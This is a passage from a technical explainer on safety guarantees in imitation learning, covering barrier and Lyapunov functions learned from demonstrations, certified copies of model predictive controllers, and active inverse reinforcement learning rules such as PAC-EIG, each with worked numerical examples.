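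3. Fit an h that is negative in the layer, positive at recorded states well inside the region, and satisfies the rate condition under the expert's recorded actions. Each condition must hold with some margin.
4. Check that the margins are large enough. If the quantity in a condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, a margin of Lε at the recorded states makes the condition hold everywhere between them.

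The result holds for every state in the region, and the recorded states don't have to be independent. But covering a region of width r in d dimensions requires on the order of (r/ε)^d states. For r/ε = 100, that is 10,000 states in two dimensions and a trillion in six. The recordings must also include the expert moving away from danger, because the rate condition depends on the expert's actions.

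Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions on a two-dimensional example. Safety required only that both coordinates stay below 1, but the learned safe region was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It was this small because the method labelled everything outside the demonstrated area as unsafe, including the harmless middle of the ring. They also describe an extension that lets engineers leave such a hole unlabelled.

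In a six-dimensional example with two aircraft on a collision course, Robey and colleagues learned one barrier function from a simulated controller and another from people playing a browser game. Both kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested. This is experimental evidence, not a proof, since they report a full check only for the two-dimensional example. One difficulty is that step 4 needs a limit on how fast the slope of h can change, and they knew of no general way to calculate that limit for neural networks other than sampling.

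Researchers have since combined barrier functions with other kinds of imitation learning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines them with constraint inference, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) applies them to adversarial imitation, the family that includes GAIL.

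### Building stability into the copy

A barrier function keeps the system out of danger, while a *Lyapunov function* V shows that it returns to a target. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. (Incremental stability instead compares two runs.) If a car's deviation x from the lane centre halves at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. For the imitator in the earlier example, whose deviations grow by a factor of 1.1, the same V rises by 21% per step. Checking V therefore reveals an instability that doesn't show up in the expert's recordings.

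Yin, Seiler and colleagues make this check part of training in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020). They start from recordings, limits on the state, and a linear model of the system. Because a neural network isn't linear, they bound each unit's response between two straight lines and prove that V falls for every response in between. Training alternates between fitting the network to the recordings and finding a V, and pushes the two towards agreement. The output is a network and a region from which the system returns to its target without breaking a limit.

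The engineer chooses how to weigh the size of the guaranteed region against accurate copying of the expert. In a lane-keeping example, increasing the weight on size fivefold made the region about 10% larger and the copy less accurate. For a model aircraft, the learned controllers had larger guaranteed regions than the expert's, so imitation can produce a more robust controller than the one it copies.

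The proof assumes that the linear model is exact. It also requires the network and V to agree completely, but Yin and colleagues report differences of 0.08 to 0.17 when training stopped in the pendulum and lane-keeping examples. An engineer can remove these differences by freezing the finished network and solving for V again, which is a much easier problem. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 10 or 16 units. The computation needed to find V during training grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of units, so doubling the number of units multiplies it by about 64.

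*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes a verifier that either certifies the Lyapunov condition or returns a counterexample for improving the controller and the Lyapunov function V. The method worked for a pendulum and for 2D and 3D models of a quadrotor drone, though the controllers didn't learn from demonstrations.

### Copying a controller that tolerates errors

*Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead in a model, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. It can keep states and actions within limits, but solving a planning problem at every step may be too slow for cheap hardware. A network trained to copy the controller runs much faster. Because the expert is a program, generating demonstrations takes only computing time.

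Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, design the expert to put up with a bad copy.

1. Choose η, the largest error in the action that the controller must tolerate.
2. Make the controller's plans keep some distance from every limit, with more distance for steps further ahead.
3. Record the controller's action in many states and train a network on them.
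4. Simulate the network from p random starting states, and count the runs in which its error stays within η at every step.
5. Accept the network if the share of such runs is high enough. Otherwise run more simulations or train again.

If the copying error never exceeds η, the system stays within all its limits and settles close to the target. These errors can't compound, because the controller's design already allows for errors as large as η.

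Hertneck and colleagues validate the network using Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of good runs is at least the observed share minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)), where p is the number of runs. Showing that at least 99% of runs are good with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 simulated runs, even if all of them are good, whereas the zero-failure formula requires 299. Their procedure also adds runs when the result falls short, which lowers the real confidence, as it does in ordinary trials. More simulated runs are easy to generate, but they can't reveal errors in the simulation model.

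*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the statistical check with a deterministic one. It limits how fast the controller's and the network's actions can change with the state, and combines these limits with how densely the training data cover the region. If each action can change by at most 5 units per unit of state, and the network reproduces the training data exactly, the two actions can differ by at most 0.1 at a distance of 0.01 from a training point. On a region one unit wide, a grid this fine has about 6 million points for four state variables and 40 trillion for eight.

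The argument fails where the controller's action jumps, for example where it switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing on the right. Somewhere in between, a smooth copy will steer straight at the obstacle. Alsmeier and colleagues require the controller's action to change gradually only along the paths the system takes. In simulations of a chemical reactor with four state variables, their network reproduced the original controller's behaviour with less computation.

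The distance that plans must keep from the limits can also grow too large. Alsmeier and colleagues calculate it as if errors were never corrected. If deviations can grow by 10% per step, the distance required 50 steps ahead is about 1,160 times the distance required one step ahead, which may leave no room to plan. Hertneck and colleagues assume that feedback can make nearby runs converge, which keeps the distance bounded.

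### Wet roads, cameras and cyclists

On the wet road, the car 50 metres from the truck at 20 m/s has a calculated margin of 10 metres but is already 30 metres too close to stop. Engineers can assume the weaker braking everywhere, but then the car can't even coast at 20 m/s within 100 metres of an obstacle, compared with 60 metres before. They also need evidence for the assumption, and showing that braking falls below the assumed strength in fewer than one drive in a million takes about 3 million drives in which it never does. But those drives can come from any car with the same brakes and tyres, and they remain valid after the policy is retrained.

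All the filter's calculations require the distance to the truck, which a car may have to estimate from camera images. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend barrier functions to this case and test them on images from a driving simulator. They assume known limits on the errors in the dynamics model and the measurements. If the estimated distance is never off by more than 5 metres, the filter can subtract 5 metres from it. But the average error on held-out images doesn't provide such a limit, because the error on a single image, such as one with glare on the lens, may be larger.

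Other road users are harder to model than brakes. If a cyclist rides towards the car at 5 m/s, h falls by 5 metres per second even under full braking, and near the edge of the safe region no action satisfies the condition. The aircraft example avoids this problem because the controller steers both aircraft. An engineer can assume the worst about other road users, for example that any parked car might pull out at any moment, but then the car may be unable to drive down the street.

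A filter can also block useful actions even when its model is perfect. With α = 0.1 instead of 1, the car has to start braking 240 metres before the truck. When no acceptable action is left, stopping isn't always a safe fallback. It works in front of an intersection, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a barrier function based only on the distance to the truck ahead doesn't include that risk.

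## Asking the expert for the most informative demonstrations

A planner with a model of the road can calculate where each action leads, but it needs the expert's behaviour to learn which outcomes the expert wants. Some demonstrations reveal far more about this than others. In the earlier example with three routes, only drives near a school could show whether the expert minds passing one.

### Updating a belief about the reward

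*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every reward the expert might have. It also needs a model of how the expert acts. Bajgar and colleagues use the same one as Brown and Niekum, known as the Boltzmann model. In state s, the expert chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / (sum of e^(βQ(s,b)) over all actions b)

Q(s,a) is again the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and a larger β means a more reliable expert. With β = 2 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the expert chooses the better one 88% of the time.

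After each demonstration, the learner multiplies the probability of every reward by the probability that an expert with that reward would have acted as recorded. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior:

p(reward | demonstrations) ∝ p(reward) · (product of P(a | s) over all recorded steps)

Suppose the bridge is closed, so the expert must choose between the ring road, which earns 6, and the hill, which earns 9, or −1 if the expert minds passing the school. With β = 0.5, an expert who doesn't mind takes the ring road in 18% of drives, and one who minds takes it in 97%. Seeing one drive on the ring road raises the learner's estimate of the probability that the expert minds from 10% to 37%. A second raises it to 76%, and a third to 94%. At 37%, the hill's average return falls to 5.3, below the ring road's 6, so a learner that maximises the average switches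 to the ring road after a single drive. A motorway drive is equally probable under both rewards, so it leaves the estimate unchanged.

### Rules that ask the wrong question

In *active* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner scores every possible starting state, requests a demonstration from the highest-scoring one, updates the posterior and repeats. The expert can drive in a simulator, which can start in situations too rare to appear in ordinary recordings. (DAgger also needs the expert during training, but it requests labels for whatever states the policy reaches.) Bajgar and colleagues show by example that each of three earlier scoring rules can waste the expert's time.

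Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active querying in 2009. Their rule picks the state where the learner is least certain about the expert's action probabilities. Suppose β = 2, and at one junction the left exit is worth either 5 or 7, with equal chances, while the right exit is worth 1. At a second junction, each exit is independently worth 3 with probability 90% and 2 otherwise. Left is certain to be best at the first junction, but the expert could go left either 99.97% or 99.999% of the time, which gives one bit of uncertainty. The second junction has only 0.86 bits, even though the learner doesn't know which exit is better there. The rule therefore picks the first junction, where the expert's answer can't improve the policy.

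In practice, the rule sorts the probabilities into buckets. With the ten buckets that Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, 99.97% and 99.999% fall in the same bucket, and the mistake disappears. It returns when left's advantage is smaller. If left were better by either 0.5 or 1, the expert would choose it 73% or 88% of the time, and those probabilities fall in different buckets.

ActiveVaR, a rule proposed by Brown, Cui and Niekum in 2018, picks the starting state where the policy's loss has the largest value at risk. Suppose a car passes two junctions in a row, where the exits at the first give rewards of 2 and −2 and those at the second give 10 and −10. The learner is given these amounts but not which exit gives which. With γ = 0.9, a car that starts at the first junction and chooses wrongly at both loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 compared with the best route, while one that starts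 at the second and chooses wrongly loses 20. The rule therefore picks the first junction. If runs start at either junction equally often, the expert's answer there lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer at the second junction would lower it to 1. The rule's choice is poor only when the expert supplies one action per query, because an expert who drove on from the first junction would reveal both answers.

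Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) choose whole demonstrations by adding up the uncertainty about the expert's next action over the expected run. But an expert's action can be unpredictable even when the learner has nothing left to learn. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail", a cell that nobody can leave and where every action has the same effect. The expert picks among the five actions at random there, so the uncertainty is as high as it can be. Under this rule, the learner keeps requesting the same demonstration from the jail forever and learns nothing from it.

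### PAC-EIG: asking where the policy may be wrong

Bajgar and colleagues designed their own rule, PAC-EIG, around the errors that a PAC guarantee has to exclude. (EIG stands for expected information gain.) It uses the *immediate regret* of a policy π in state s,

V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

where V(s) is the value of the best action. This is the loss from a single choice, assuming that every later choice is optimal. In the example with two junctions, a wrong turn has an immediate regret of 4 at the first junction and 20 at the second, so the later mistake no longer inflates the score of the earlier junction.

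The rule compares the policy's action with each alternative separately. Suppose the policy takes an action worth 0, while two other actions are worth 50 and −100, but we don't know which is which. The immediate regret is certainly 50, so a rule based only on uncertainty about that total would not request a demonstration, even though the policy is certainly wrong. But the regret relative to each alternative is uncertain, because it could be either 50 or 0.

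For every state s and alternative action a, the learner calculates max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))) and sorts it into three classes:

- "correct" if it is 0
- "approximately correct" if it is above 0 but below ε(1−γ)
- "not correct" if it is ε(1−γ) or more

The threshold contains 1−γ because the policy may lose a little at every step, and the discounted total of these losses is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest one. A policy that is at least approximately correct in every state therefore has regret below ε.

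The learner doesn't know the true classes, but each reward in the posterior implies one complete set of them. A starting state's score is how much a demonstration from there would reduce the uncertainty about the classes, on average.

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior and work out the classes under each.
2. For each drawn reward, simulate how an expert with that reward would act from the starting state.
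3. Compare the probability of the simulated run given its classes with its probability under the whole posterior, and take the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Average these logarithms over all the draws.

In the jail, the expert acts the same way under every reward, so all the ratios are 1 and the score is zero.

While it is still asking for demonstrations, the learner uses an interim policy that takes the action most likely to be best in each state. This gives the policy a reasonable chance of being right, which the proof requires. Bajgar and colleagues also define Reward-EIG, which measures information about the reward itself.

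### Why the number of queries is finite, and so large

Earlier guarantees for active querying assumed that the expert never makes mistakes. One answer per state then reveals a best action, so 100 queries are enough for 100 states. PAC-EIG has the first guarantee that allows for mistakes. Its proof has three steps, in which S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

1. If no policy meets the (ε, δ) criterion yet, the interim policy has more than a δ chance of a regret of at least ε. A regret that large requires an immediate regret of at least ε(1−γ) somewhere. Since there are only S states, at least one of them has a chance of δ/S or more of being such a place.
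2. In that state, the interim action also has at least a 1/A chance of being the best. The expert would act differently in the two cases, so watching the expert there must supply some information.
3. The total uncertainty about the classes is finite at the start. If every query removes at least a fixed amount on average, the learner must meet the criterion eventually.

The first theorem states how much information the best query supplies:

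minimum gain = δ · (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A−1)³S)

The second theorem divides the initial uncertainty by this amount:

expected number of queries ≤ ln 3 · S · A · (A−1) / minimum gain

With 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, Step 1 leaves a one-in-3,000 chance that a particular alternative beats the interim action by the threshold of 0.01. The proof guarantees that the expert's action probabilities differ by only 0.16 percentage points between the case where it does and the case where it doesn't. Squaring this difference and multiplying by the one-in-3,000 chance gives an information gain of 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per query, compared with 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. The initial uncertainty is at most 1,318 nats, so the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹² queries, or 47,000 years at one query per second.

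Halving ε roughly quadruples this number, and halving δ doubles it. The dependence on δ is worse than in the bounds for feature matching and cloning, where δ appears only in a logarithm.

Much of the bound's size comes from treating near-ties as if they occurred everywhere. When two actions differ by exactly 0.01, an expert with β = 4 picks the better one only 51% of the time. Telling 51% from 49% with an error chance of one in a thousand takes about 24,000 observations. If all 100 states had two actions this close, about 2.4 million observations would be enough, so the bound is several hundred thousand times too high even for a deliberately hard grid. The rest of the excess comes from the proof, which assumes at each step that the probability is spread as thinly as possible over states and actions. The proof also doesn't use what an answer in one state reveals about others. Bajgar and colleagues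 don't claim that the bound is tight, but it does establish that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in the way the jail example shows.

### Three grid experiments

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of grid, with 16 random versions of each. Each of the expert's intended moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random action.

| Grid | Expert's answer to a query | Result |
|---|---|---|
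| 6 by 6, with a jail and three types of obstacle | A full demonstration | PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 versions. Kweon and colleagues' rule asked only about the jail. |
| 10 by 10, with two possible starting cells | One action | A weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by about query 50, ahead of all other rules. |
| 8 by 8, starting anywhere | One action, or up to five steps | ActiveVaR did about as well as PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG. The other earlier rules did worse. |

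On the 10 by 10 grid, the weighted version also met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 queries. With the grid's five actions, including staying in place, the theorem's upper bound is 9.1 × 10¹² queries. Fifty answers from a choice of five provide at most about 80 nats of information, under 4% of the initial uncertainty that the bound assumes, so most of that uncertainty was either absent or did not need to be resolved to meet the criterion.

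However, the theorem covers the unweighted rule, which did only about as well as ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG on this grid. The weighted version multiplies each immediate regret by how often the policy visits the state, with later visits counting for less. On a grid with only two starting cells, this avoids asking about areas the policy rarely enters. The proof doesn't directly apply to this version, because Bajgar and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.01. A total regret of 0.1 could consist of 0.001 from each of 100 states, and the weighted rule would then class every state as approximately correct.

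The weighting also creates a safety risk. Suppose a wrong action adds 100 units of regret in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Its weighted regret is at most 0.01, right at the threshold, so the rule is unlikely to select rarer situations with the same regret for demonstration. The unweighted rule does not discount situations for being rare.

A sophisticated rule for choosing queries isn't always worth the trouble. ActiveVaR did well on the 8 by 8 grid, so its flaw in the two-junction example need not matter much in practice. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared active querying, which chooses queries for the information they provide, with random querying in a simulated human–robot system. Random querying did better on the easiest subset of problems. Noise in the answers increased the relative benefit of active querying, but the benefit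 levelled off where the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

### Learning the reward can cost more than learning the policy

A policy only has to rank the actions in each state. Once the demonstrations show that lava is bad enough to avoid, the policy is the same whether the penalty for stepping into it is 60 units or 90. Reward-EIG may keep selecting demonstrations to narrow down the penalty, while PAC-EIG stops doing so.

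Several rewards can also explain the same behaviour perfectly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data it takes to recover the whole set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, with an error of at most ε in any reward. Their main lower bound assumes the learner already knows the expert's policy. It counts simulated steps, in which the learner picks a state and an action and observes the next state, rather than demonstrations. The table gives this result and two others for dynamics and policies that stay the same at every step, where H is the horizon.

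| Already known | One sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | One simulated step | At least on the order of H²SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S) |
| The dynamics, and that the expert is deterministic | The expert's action in one state | S |
| The dynamics, and that the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least q | The expert's action in one state | At least S · log(1/δ) / (4 · log(1/(1−q))) |

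With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.03, the first row gives about 4 × 10¹² simulated steps, times an unstated constant. For q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bottom row gives at least about 710 expert answers, because the learner needs enough answers to avoid missing an action the expert sometimes takes. Most of the work is in learning the dynamics, which takes simulator time but none of the expert's.

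Metelli and colleagues show that an accurate set of rewards is enough for a good policy, with an error that grows in proportion to the horizon. A good policy doesn't require an accurate set, though, and finding a single suitable reward is easier than finding all of them. When the expert's policy is given, Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sample count on the order of d² · log(SA), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

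The extra work of inferring a reward can be worthwhile when the policy has to work in several environments. A cloned policy for dry roads may fail on ice, but a planner can use the same reward with a model of either surface. But demonstrations in one environment don't reveal the whole reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates, such as the friction of an object or the condition of a road in a simulator. Their method first cycles through all the available environments, then picks the one expected to give the most information about poorly determined parts of the reward.

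After the first phase, the largest gap in any of these environments shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under PAC-EIG's bound, and δ appears only in a logarithm. However, Villin and colleagues measure the learner's gap to the noisy expert, while PAC-EIG's bound measures its gap to the best possible policy. In a new environment, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives in the old ones.

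In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start reached the same gap with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The rule often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert's aimless wandering there showed that all the reachable cells were equally good. Active choice brought no benefit when all the environments revealed the same information. As with PAC-EIG, the theorem doesn't cover the version with the best results, because it requires the first phase. Villin and colleagues also can't calculate how long that phase should last, because that depends on the unknown reward.

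### What the guarantee takes for granted

PAC-EIG requires the true dynamics. Metelli and colleagues show how a small error in the dynamics can reverse a conclusion about the reward. In their example, an expert chooses between two actions, each of which leads to either place A or place B. The first action reaches each place half the time, and the second makes A very slightly more likely. The expert prefers the second action, so it must like A at least as much as B. If the learner's model instead has the second action making B slightly more likely, the learner concludes the opposite.

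Active querying also requires the right β, the parameter for how reliably the expert chooses the better action. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 and the learner has no idea which is better. If it assumes β = 4, one observed choice makes it 98% certain, but if the expert's true β is 1, that choice is right only 73% of the time. Such an error can be harder to correct with active querying than with ordinary recordings, because the learner is already nearly certain and asks about something else. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of true and assumed β on small grids. Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, and even helped when there were very few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum likewise found that their bound failed when they assumed far too reliable an expert.

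If the prior rules out the expert's true reward, no number of demonstrations can correct the mistake, because a reward with zero prior probability keeps zero probability. In the grid with the jail, the prior only allowed penalties from 0 to 100 units for each obstacle, so the learner could never have discovered that an expert liked walking through mud. The experiments on the two random grids didn't test this problem, because the true rewards came from the same distribution that the learner used as its prior.

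The learner also needs an accurate posterior, which it can only approximate. On the 10 by 10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues kept about 500 draws at each step, enough to check a δ of 0.1 but not 0.001. Faster approximations can be badly overconfident. In the 2026 paper, an older method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for the new method, and active querying based on the older method stalled after 10 queries.

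The bound applies only when the number of states is finite, and it grows with the square of that number, so having a million states instead of 100 would multiply it by 100 million. The 2026 method can handle continuous states. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose state consists of eight numbers, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR clearly outperformed random querying. This experimental result comes without a guarantee, and PAC-EIG wasn't tested.

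Finally, the expert has to behave the same way in a staged situation as in a real one. The Boltzmann model uses the same β everywhere, but a driver who has never had to avoid a child on the road may choose much less reliably in that situation than in ordinary traffic. A driver in a simulator may also brake sooner than on a real road because they expect trouble, or take risks because nobody can get hurt. If the run starts in the middle of an emergency, the driver hasn't seen the seconds leading up to it. The learner would treat all of these differences as information about the reward. Engineers could check for them by comparing staged demonstrations with real ones, but ordinary recordings contain very few examples of the rarest situations.
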